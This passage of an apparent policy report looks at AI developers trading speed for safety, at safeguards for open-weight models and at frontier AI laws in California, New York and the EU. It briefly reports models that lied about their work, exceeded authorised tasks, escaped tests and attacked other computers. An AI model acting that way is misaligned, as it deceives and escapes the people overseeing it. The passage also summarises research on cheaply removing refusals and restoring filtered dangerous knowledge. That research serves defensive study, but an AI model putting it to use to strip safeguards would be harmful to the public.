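Developers have also given up speed for safety. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. The company gave access only to about a dozen large companies and some 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic said its own safety framework had not required this restriction. Amodei wrote in June that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape".

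The cost of restricting Mythos Preview depends on how many customers Anthropic could have served. Its annual revenue was then running at about $30 billion. If a general release would have raised that by 10% for three months, the company gave up about $750 million in sales, in addition to the $100 million in free use it offered participants. But the model was expensive to run, and if Anthropic lacked the chips to offer it widely, the restriction cost much less. The publicity may also have attracted business. Fear of a rival clearly did not force a general release, but the restriction may not have reduced Anthropic's profit.

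OpenAI's clearest act of restraint was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra in September. It had planned to release the model in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The reported problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

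A replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so OpenAI lost less than two months of sales of an improved model, plus the work of preparing the one it shelved. OpenAI was plausibly concerned about safety, but it could also have been concerned about sales, because few businesses want an agent that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions. The company was also still answering for Hugging Face, and the news broke a day before its president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord. After the events of that summer, releasing the model could have hurt OpenAI more than withholding it.

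### Anthropic slows down

Anthropic took three further steps that autumn. The embedded evaluators, who have already started work, do not delay a model, but they take up staff time, see commercial secrets and can embarrass the company. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) mentioned that finding in reporting the company's next announcement.

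In that announcement, on 30 November, Amodei introduced a 14-day wait before a new model may help to build its successors (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). METR's figure allows a rough estimate of the work lost. If three new models had contributed equally to the doubling in speed, each would have made research about 26% faster, and a two-week wait would lose less than four days' work per model. The loss would be greater if later models sped up research more.

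The third step was a bigger sacrifice, as Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve alignment and the security of its weights. This delayed the first and largest phase of training by at least six weeks. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress on safety was too slow.

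He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. The financial cost of a delay depends on what rivals do. Suppose the next model would earn an extra $500 million a week until a competitor matched it. A six-week delay would cost $3 billion if the competitor's release date stayed the same, but almost nothing in lost advantage if the competitor were equally late. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission, but he doesn't say how much.

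Investors did not treat the delay as a disaster. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, adding about $190 billion to its value, but not all of this should be credited to safety. The Korean market report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) notes that the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, which attracted bargain hunters, and that other AI companies rose too. Alphabet, Google's parent, gained 7.4%. Had Anthropic risen only that much, it would have gained about $90 billion, which leaves about $100 billion to explain. The delay may account for some of that, but so may Anthropic's discovery of a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which Reuters reported the same day.

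Several motives besides safety fit the timing. The announcement came 12 days after the Center for AI Safety's statement, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described it as coming amid mounting criticism from the safety community. Commenters on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, suggested that Anthropic might have reached a natural gap between training runs and be using its chips to refine models it had already pretrained. They also suggested that it might have felt able to slow down because OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time and Chinese developers were falling behind.

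The transfer of 100 people is evidence that Anthropic changed its priorities, since a natural gap would not explain it. But the suggestion about rivals is hard to dismiss, because Anthropic slowed down while its nearest American competitor was also slowing down. The decision therefore shows little about what Anthropic would do if it were falling behind.

The table gives a judgement on how each act of restraint would have fared if a rival had pulled clearly ahead.

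| Restraint | Would it have lasted? |
|---|---|
| Limited release of Mythos Preview | Probably not for long, because customers could have bought a similar model elsewhere |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably for weeks, since its faults also made it a worse product, but OpenAI would have hurried the replacement |
| Embedded evaluators | Probably, because they hardly slow development and dismissing them would attract attention |
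| 14-day wait | Probably, unless each new model began to speed up research much more than the last |
| Pretraining delay | Doubtful, because Anthropic's own policy no longer requires a delay once it believes it has lost a significant lead |

Amodei rejects a general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That limit sounds sincere, but Anthropic would decide for itself when it had reached it. Karpf gave another reason for doubt in September, pointing out that the company was preparing to sell shares.

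### The cases outsiders never see

All these cases became public because somebody disclosed them, so counting them may not show how often developers chose safety over speed. Suppose a company faces 20 conflicts between safety and speed in a year and chooses speed in 15. If it announces all five cases in which it chose safety and reporters uncover two of the others, the public will see it choose safety in five cases out of seven. Public cases can also make developers look worse than they are, since former employees and journalists look for failures, and nobody reports it when a manager quietly postpones a launch for another week of tests.

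The companies also disclose different amounts. According to 杨's summary, OpenAI had the largest number of worrying incidents, more than a dozen, including attempts to break into US government websites. Google, Meta and Anthropic had also reported systems that escaped from tests and attacked other computers. OpenAI's larger total could reflect worse safeguards, more testing or closer scrutiny. Nearly all the detailed evidence about motives comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, so we can learn little from it about how xAI or the Chinese developers decide.

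Companies control much of the remaining evidence, too. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) identified matters that OpenAI had not disclosed even after it and METR published their reports. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log such events systematically and let outsiders investigate the worst. Researchers could learn more about competition from these logs if companies also recorded each decision to stop or continue a run, with the reason. OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the tests continue became public only after the agents had attacked another company.

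## Whether safeguards survive the release of weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer rely on account checks, filters, monitoring or the power to withdraw the model, even if it puts safety ahead of speed. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published filters to go with their open-weight models, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs such a model can easily turn the filter off. These filters are useful to a business that wants to prevent harmful output from its chatbot, but they don't stop someone who wants to misuse the model.

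In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

Published weights carry only the safeguards that training put into them. These include a tendency to refuse certain requests and, if the developer removed dangerous material from the data before training, gaps in what the model knows. The tendency to refuse is easy to remove, but the gaps last longer if the missing material is hard to find.

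### Learned refusals

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so further training can remove the refusals cheaply. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Further training can also weaken refusals by accident. A hospital that trains a model on its own records may make it more likely to comply with harmful requests, and standard tests may not reveal the change.

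Researchers have tried to remove the knowledge itself after training, a process they call "unlearning". The inventors of these methods often report that a model withstands thousands of examples of hostile retraining. But Casper and colleagues find that even the best methods last for only several hundred steps, or small updates of the weights, when other researchers attack the same kinds of models. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. A developer's own claim that its open-weight model resists tampering therefore deserves little trust until outsiders have attacked the model.

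Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may also use an open-weight model to look for weaknesses in similar hosted models, because the developer's monitoring makes it harder to search the hosted models directly.

### Removing dangerous material before training

Developers don't need to make a model unlearn dangerous information if it never learned it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program first searched each document for terms associated with risky biology. The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two such terms, about 8% of the main training text. A milder version used a small language model in the last phase of training to identify flagged documents that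 were harmless and keep them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the results with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, when chance is 25%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and they did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

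The team then tried to teach the models the missing biology, using 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models protected by the best methods applied after a model is first trained. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore the filtered models' dangerous knowledge, but it quickly defeated "circuit breaking", a leading alternative that scrambles a model's internal handling of dangerous topics.

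But 10,000 steps is not much work, since the attack used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that such an attack costs about $50 in computing time, and they treat 10,000 steps as roughly what it takes to restore the lost knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can manage 100 steps can manage thousands. They think the real obstacle may be finding good training material, because the research collection they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to produce. If so, a filter protects the public only to the extent that the missing material is hard to get.

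Someone can also supply the missing information in a question. When the team gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models used it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods work better together, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined supplied text with further training. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can already find the right text may gain little from the model. However, a novice may not understand the text without help. A model that knows nothing about a subject may be worse at searching for information on it, as human novices are, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

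Two other teams tried different ways of keeping knowledge out of a model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents from the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) directed each sensitive subject into a small add-on module that a developer can delete. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied specialised models that predict how proteins behave.

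| What researchers kept out | Number of weights | Before an attack | After an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tokens | 61 million to 1.8 billion | The largest model handled medical text like an unfiltered one trained with a 7,000th of the computing power | Ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method |
| Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, each in its own module | 50 million to 5 billion | Close to a model that had never seen the material | About as robust as filtering, but only against a small attack |
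| Viral proteins | 8 million to 3 billion | Worse predictions for viral proteins, hardly any change for others | Almost full recovery for under $80 |

In all three studies the effect grew with the size of the model. This is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is hundreds of times smaller than the biggest open-weight ones. The modules also let a developer get several versions of a model from a single training run. The developer could publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model to vetted biologists on its own servers. But Roland and colleagues attacked their models with only about 0.5 million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge.

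The protein study is the most worrying, because the missing data are mostly public and cheap to collect. The cost of restoring a model rose with its size, roughly in proportion between the two largest models. If that continued, a model 100 times larger would cost about $8,000 to restore, which an organised group could easily afford. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and that controlling access to the models or the data may be necessary. They found some support for controlling data, since their models learned little about the removed virus families from the families that remained.

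Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss and found no substantial effect on the model's knowledge. Filtering removes knowledge better than it changes behaviour. Removing toxic text has sometimes made models easier to trick into harmful behaviour, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to abusive text to recognise and refuse abuse. Filtering out hacking knowledge poses a different problem, because defenders use much of the same knowledge as attackers.

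### Testing the version an attacker would make

A developer that cannot make its safeguards last can still find out how dangerous the model would be without them. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to build the most harmful version an outsider could make. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a seven-figure computing budget who could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. Then they trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

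On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the altered version scored above OpenAI's baseline for human experts. A developer that tested only the model it planned to publish would not have learned that an altered version could score this high.

Wallace and colleagues compared the altered models with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. In biology, they also compared the altered models with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

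| Test | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own biology tests | One point better than o3 on one test and worse on the rest; generally the most capable open-weight model |
| Biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation | About level with o3, and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 |
| Hacking contests | Below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | No success without hints, which was also true of o3 |

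According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach the High capability level in either field. The added risk compared with other open-weight models also looked small, and OpenAI released the weights.

This was a serious test, but it had gaps. Wallace and colleagues had limited training data, used simple tools and did not restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, so a determined attacker might do better. They did not alter the rival models in the same way, which may have made gpt-oss look more exceptional than it was. Outside groups gave advice, but OpenAI set the threshold and judged the result.

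The conclusion also applies only to that model. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued, even small open-weight models might reach High. Six months after the release, OpenAI rated one of its hosted models, GPT-5.3-Codex, High for hacking. If an open-weight model reached the same level, then under the test its developer should not publish it, or at least not yet.

### What developers report

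Few developers have published anything comparable. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models, each from a different organisation, released between January and October 2025. Six reports described some effort to remove harmful data, at lengths ranging from a sentence to a whole section. Only OpenAI reported testing a deliberately altered model. No report mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or making copies traceable. Some developers may have done more than they reported.

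Safeguards and testing differ widely even between models of similar ability. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published similar models without presenting comparable tests. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic had given Claude Opus 4 extra safeguards against helping people make weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, which came with few constraints, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks that July, as Özcan and colleagues note in *Beyond the Binary*. General benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so R1 was not necessarily the more dangerous model, but nobody had published the tests that would show which was. At that time, Mistral offered a framework for moderating inputs but no further testing of its models' capabilities.

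Developers can improve their practice quickly when they want to. Z.AI's 2025 report on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the safeguards that Casper and colleagues looked for. The company later released GLM-5.3 in stages, with the weights last.

Moonshot AI took a different step in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before it released the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the announcement as an unusually frank launch post, though not a technical report. The announcement explains how Moonshot measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Moonshot first offered the model through its own servers and promised the weights within about a week and a half.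 People can now download them from the company's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face.

A leading Chinese developer thus chose to make an open-weight model worse at something customers might pay for, which is evidence against the view that competition always rules out restraint. It is less clear how long the limit on the model will last. K3.1 Pro shares a base with the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If Moonshot cut the data only from that later stage, the base may still contain what it had learned about hacking, and research on unlearning suggests that outsiders could restore much of it. Kimi K3's weights are also public, so the cut can at most limit what the new model adds. The most useful evidence would come from outsiders training the model further and measuring how much hacking ability returns.

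### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues want access to depend on each model's test results. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as they must apply to use the medical records in UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a closed computing environment without receiving the weights. Government AI safety institutes and experts in fields such as biosecurity would help set the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

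The plan fits the technical evidence because it relies on controlling access when safeguards inside the model are weak. Its main weakness is that a single leak would turn a restricted release into a public one. Suppose each approved laboratory had a 1% chance per year of leaking its copy. The chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 18% with 20 laboratories and 87% with 200. Verified downloads therefore suit only a small group, or models whose leak would be tolerable. The closed environment is safer because the weights stay in one place, but it can't offer the independence that leads many users to choose open weights.

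Engineers are working on technical compromises. A developer could publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own server, so that nobody else could run the whole model alone. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions, and that constant communication with the server slows the model. A developer could also encrypt a model so that it runs only with the developer's cooperation, but this is currently practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a frontier model has.

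The simplest form of staged release is to offer hosted access before releasing the weights, and any developer can do this now. But it doesn't make the safeguards more durable, so it helps only if the developer is willing to cancel the release when the results from the hosted stage are bad.

### Who answers for a modified model

Once other people can change a model, they can make it dangerous too. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) consider three ways lawmakers could respond.

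| Option | What it could involve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Put duties on those who modify models | Testing the altered model for new dangers and reporting incidents | They are numerous, spread across the world and may know too little about the original model |
| Put duties on the original developer | Building in safeguards and limiting what others can change | Nobody can foresee every change, and a cautious developer may forbid harmless ones |
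| Add no new regulation | Clarifying who is liable under existing law and publishing voluntary guidance | It may do too little to reduce the risk |

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for everyone and expect duties on original developers to be necessary. They would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer inspect the data customers use to retrain the model or refuse dangerous changes, as it could if it hosted the model. It can only write its limits into a licence. For open-weight models, the original developer's duty therefore has to apply before release, when the developer can still filter the training data, test an altered version and decide not to publish.

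Duties on modifiers would work best for businesses that don't intend harm. A company that adapts a model for hospitals can check whether it still refuses harmful requests, and a regulator can find the company if it doesn't check. These duties would not stop a criminal, and investigators may struggle to trace an altered model to its source. Current methods can compare two models with little computation, but mapping how all the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons, and common modifications can erase the hidden marks that developers put in a model to identify it.

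These limits are a reason to place the heaviest duty on the original developer, and a lighter duty to retest on businesses that make substantial changes. The original developer has the most money, knows the model best, and makes the only irreversible decision, which is to release the weights.

### Which risks a willing developer can control

A willing developer can release a model's weights with adequate safety today if skilled testers cannot make the model dangerous. Most open-weight models probably pass this test, but the developer has to repeat it for each more capable successor. If a model fails, whether its weights can still be released safely depends on the kind of harm it could do.

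Filtering offers the most protection against biological misuse. If a developer removes the relevant material thoroughly and the material is hard to collect, a novice with a downloaded model may get little expert help. But a group that already has the material and some technical skill could restore the knowledge for very little money. The developer can therefore reduce the number of people able to misuse the model, but cannot promise that nobody will. Whether that is adequate depends on how much harm one successful group could do, which could be enormous if it caused a pandemic.

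Developers can do much less about abusive images. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, according to Casper and colleagues. Many suitable models are already in circulation, so stopping these images falls mostly to police and the sites that distribute modified models.

Hacking is the hardest case for a developer that wants to publish a frontier model. Roland and colleagues isolated knowledge from cybersecurity papers, but only in small models, and knowing the literature is different from being able to break into a network. No one has yet shown that a highly capable programming model can lose its ability to attack systems, and not regain it after determined retraining, while remaining useful to programmers. Until someone does, a developer whose model could carry out serious attacks once altered should keep the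 weights private and give defenders hosted access first.

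## What binding rules require, and what they have changed

Whether a developer must keep the weights of a dangerous model private depends partly on where it does business. In California and, from January 2027, in New York, it depends mostly on the developer's own safety framework, which the law requires it to publish and follow. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks and lets a regulator judge whether they have done enough. None of these laws requires developers to get official permission before training or releasing a model.

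### How two states settled on weaker rules

California nearly adopted a stricter law in 2024, when its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

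Much of the fight over SB 1047 concerned modified open-weight models. Under the bill, the original developer would have stayed responsible for altered versions of its model unless someone else had spent at least $10 million retraining it. Opponents, including Meta, argued that no developer could answer for what strangers did with its weights and that companies would stop publishing them. Supporters replied that removing safeguards was cheap and easy to foresee. Researchers later restored a filtered model's dangerous knowledge for less than $100, which supports that reply. But the result also strengthens the worry that companies would stop publishing weights, because if no known safeguard survives determined retraining, a developer of a dangerous enough model could take reasonable care only by keeping the weights private.

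Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a less strict successor. Legislators weakened SB 53 too before passing it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025), they responded to opponents by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030 and by raising the revenue at which the main duties begin from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

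New York went through something similar. In June 2025, its legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that text from California's law replaced much of the original. The final law drops the prohibition and lowers the top fine to $3 million.

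### Three laws compared

The table sets out the two state laws beside the European Union's AI Act, as it applies to general-purpose models.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Trigger for the main duties | More than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | The same | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the European Commission |
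| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model | The same, plus registering with the state and paying for supervision | Test the model, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and secure the model |
| Open-weight models | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt from some paperwork, but only below the trigger |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
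| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with an office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both state laws deal only with catastrophic risk. New York's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Neither law covers fraud, harassment or ordinary accidents, however common they become.

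The definition also includes a version of marginal risk. A developer can ignore the danger from information that anyone could find in a similar form elsewhere, but the other source must be "other than a foundation model", as Mayer Brown (2025) notes of California's law. A company therefore can't defend a release by saying that a rival's model already gives the same answers. This restriction guards against the build-up of small risks that Bengio and colleagues warned about.

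A large developer's framework must describe how the developer sets danger thresholds, responds when a model crosses one, uses outside assessors, and manages risks from models that only its own staff use. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. It may redact trade secrets, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years. Another analysis by the California State Assembly explains that a developer that passes the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold has to publish only a basic report. A start-up with billions in investment and few customers could therefore train a frontier model and publish little more than the model's release date and intended uses.

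Large developers may not operate a frontier model in New York without registering. This is a bit like a licence, but developers provide names, addresses, owners and contacts, and don't have to show that a model is safe. Missing or false statements can cost them $1,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk. The amended act provides for further rulemaking, so New York may be able to tighten its requirements without a new statute.

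The European rules have two levels. Any developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also place a model trained with fewer operations at this level based on its capabilities.

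A developer may use the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that it meets these duties. The Code names four risks that signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must usually bring in outside evaluators, and they agree not to proceed with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the full Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta has the same legal duties but must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

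None of the three laws has a special test for publishing weights. New York's act defines deployment to include making a model available for "modification" or "copying", so publishing the weights requires the same report as opening a hosted service. Neither state requires a developer to test an altered version or offer hosted access first. The Commission could demand such steps from the developer of a model above its threshold, but an order to withdraw the model would come too late once the weights were public.

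Someone who modifies another company's model usually owes nothing under any of these rules. The Commission's guidelines treat a modifier as a new developer only if the retraining used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The attack that restored dangerous biology knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' models would fall far below that threshold. Exempting most modifiers is defensible, because a hospital that adjusts a model should not have to file reports on bioweapons. But it means only the original developer can have a duty to anticipate retraining that uses little computing power.

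### What a compute trigger catches

All three laws begin with training compute. The estimate applied earlier to Meta's Llama models can be written as

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the model's weights. Processing one token takes roughly two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any one token, and for those the formula counts only the active weights.

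Training a model with one trillion active weights on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds both the American and European thresholds. Training one with 100 billion active weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the European threshold and less than a tenth of the American one.

A trigger of this kind can miss a very capable model. DeepSeek's V3, the base of its R1 model, has 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European trigger and a thirtieth of the American one. By July 2025, R1 was outscoring Claude Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The Commission could designate such a model individually, but California and New York have no equivalent power.

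As training becomes more efficient, a fixed computing threshold will miss more models with the abilities it was written to catch. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations today could be matched with 10²⁵ in a little over three years. The Commission can change its threshold without a new law. In California, legislators removed the attorney general's power to change the threshold, so the state's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

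Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on which computation the law counts. Suppose a developer has a large model with one trillion active weights write five trillion tokens of training text, then trains the 100-billion-weight model above on 15 trillion tokens that include this text. Writing the text takes about 10²⁵ operations, at two per weight for each token. The AI Act's preamble counts generating synthetic data, which brings the smaller model's total to 1.9 × 10²⁵, over the European trigger. New York's definition lists the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention generating data. A developer could also improve a model without adding to its training compute, by letting it reason for longer on each question or giving it better tools.

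Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal for a federal law, would instead cover developers according to their annual spending on AI research and development. That would cover every model from a big company, including small ones trained on a larger model's answers, but it would miss a dangerous model from a developer that spends little. Either trigger does least harm when it decides only who must run tests, as in the NTIA approach described earlier, because a careful company covered by mistake would then only have to do some testing.

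### Following one's own policy and meeting someone else's

SB 53 and the RAISE Act make a developer's promises legally binding, but the developer still decides how much to promise. California State Assembly staff wrote that an earlier draft of SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans.

| Duty | Who decides how safe is safe enough | Where it applies | Effect on a race to lower safeguards |
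|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy and test results | The developer | All three laws, in different forms | Rivals, staff and customers can see a lapse, if they care about it |
| Follow the published policy | The developer | California and New York | Prevents broken promises, but not weaker ones |
| Meet an outside standard | A regulator or legislature | The AI Act, in part | Prevents the race, if the penalty is large enough |
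| Obtain approval | A regulator, before training or release | None of the three | Prevents the race and may prevent the harm |

In the two-developer game described earlier, a developer that skipped safeguards while its rival kept them netted 60 instead of 40. Suppose a law fines developers 100 for breaking their own frameworks. Neither will break its framework, but either can leave the expensive safeguards out of it and still net 60 if its rival includes them. Both therefore write weak frameworks and end up with 30 each, as they would have without the law.

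Existing frameworks give companies room to relax their safeguards without breaking their commitments. For example, if OpenAI used the clause that lets it relax safeguards after a rival's release, it would still be following its framework. In New York, a company that weakens its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. Legal enforcement also gives companies that fear legal action a new reason to keep their promises vague.

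The competition argument therefore gives only modest support to laws of this kind. They make secret lapses riskier, and in Fudenberg and Koh's models, rivals hold back more easily when they can see each other's conduct. A separate rule against materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk also helps, because it forbids a company that promises little from pretending to do more. But if competition is lowering safeguards, the remedy is a minimum standard that every competitor must meet, with an expected penalty greater than the gain from falling short.

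The AI Act comes closest to that. It requires developers to reduce systemic risk, and the Commission can reject a developer's view of what is enough. But the Act contains no figure for acceptable risk, and the Code lets signatories propose their own criteria, so the strictness of the standard has so far depended on how much the Commission's staff can demand.

Competition alone does not justify requiring prior approval, because a fine can deter a company from skipping safeguards without any official approving each model. Approval makes sense where the harm would exceed anything the company could pay, or where nobody can undo the decision. Publishing the weights of a highly capable model may meet both conditions. An update to a hosted chatbot usually meets neither, so requiring approval for every update would cause delay for little benefit.

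### The Codex allegation

In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the watchdog The Midas Project alleged that the GPT-5.3-Codex release described earlier had broken the law as well as OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It kept to its narrower reading of the framework and added that its tests had not found that the model could work independently for long periods.

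A watchdog's allegation does not establish a violation, and only the attorney general can seek a penalty. Still, the case shows that under SB 53 a court could decide what an ambiguous sentence in OpenAI's framework means, whereas OpenAI had the final say before 2026. Acting in good faith also might not protect OpenAI. In New York's nearly identical text, the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith covers only the rule on misleading statements, and failing to follow one's framework is a separate violation.

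Even if OpenAI lost, the fine would be small. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, which a company of Anthropic's size, with revenue of about $30 billion a year in the spring of 2026, takes in every 18 minutes or so. If delaying a model by a week costs even $50 million, that fine would be a fiftieth of what a company saves by not waiting. A finding against OpenAI would do more damage to its reputation than the fine would do to its finances, and might help people suing over a resulting harm. OpenAI could also avoid a similar dispute by rewriting the sentence.

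Anthropic's conduct that month is a second test of SB 53, which was meant to hold companies to their promises. In December 2025, Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for the law and kept its better-known scaling policy as a voluntary document. In February, the law's second month, it weakened the voluntary policy's pledge to pause, the most discussed safety promise in the industry. SB 53 did not prevent this. Even if the pledge had been in the compliance framework, the law would have allowed Anthropic to weaken it as long as the company published the change and a justification.

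### Incidents that the laws barely reach

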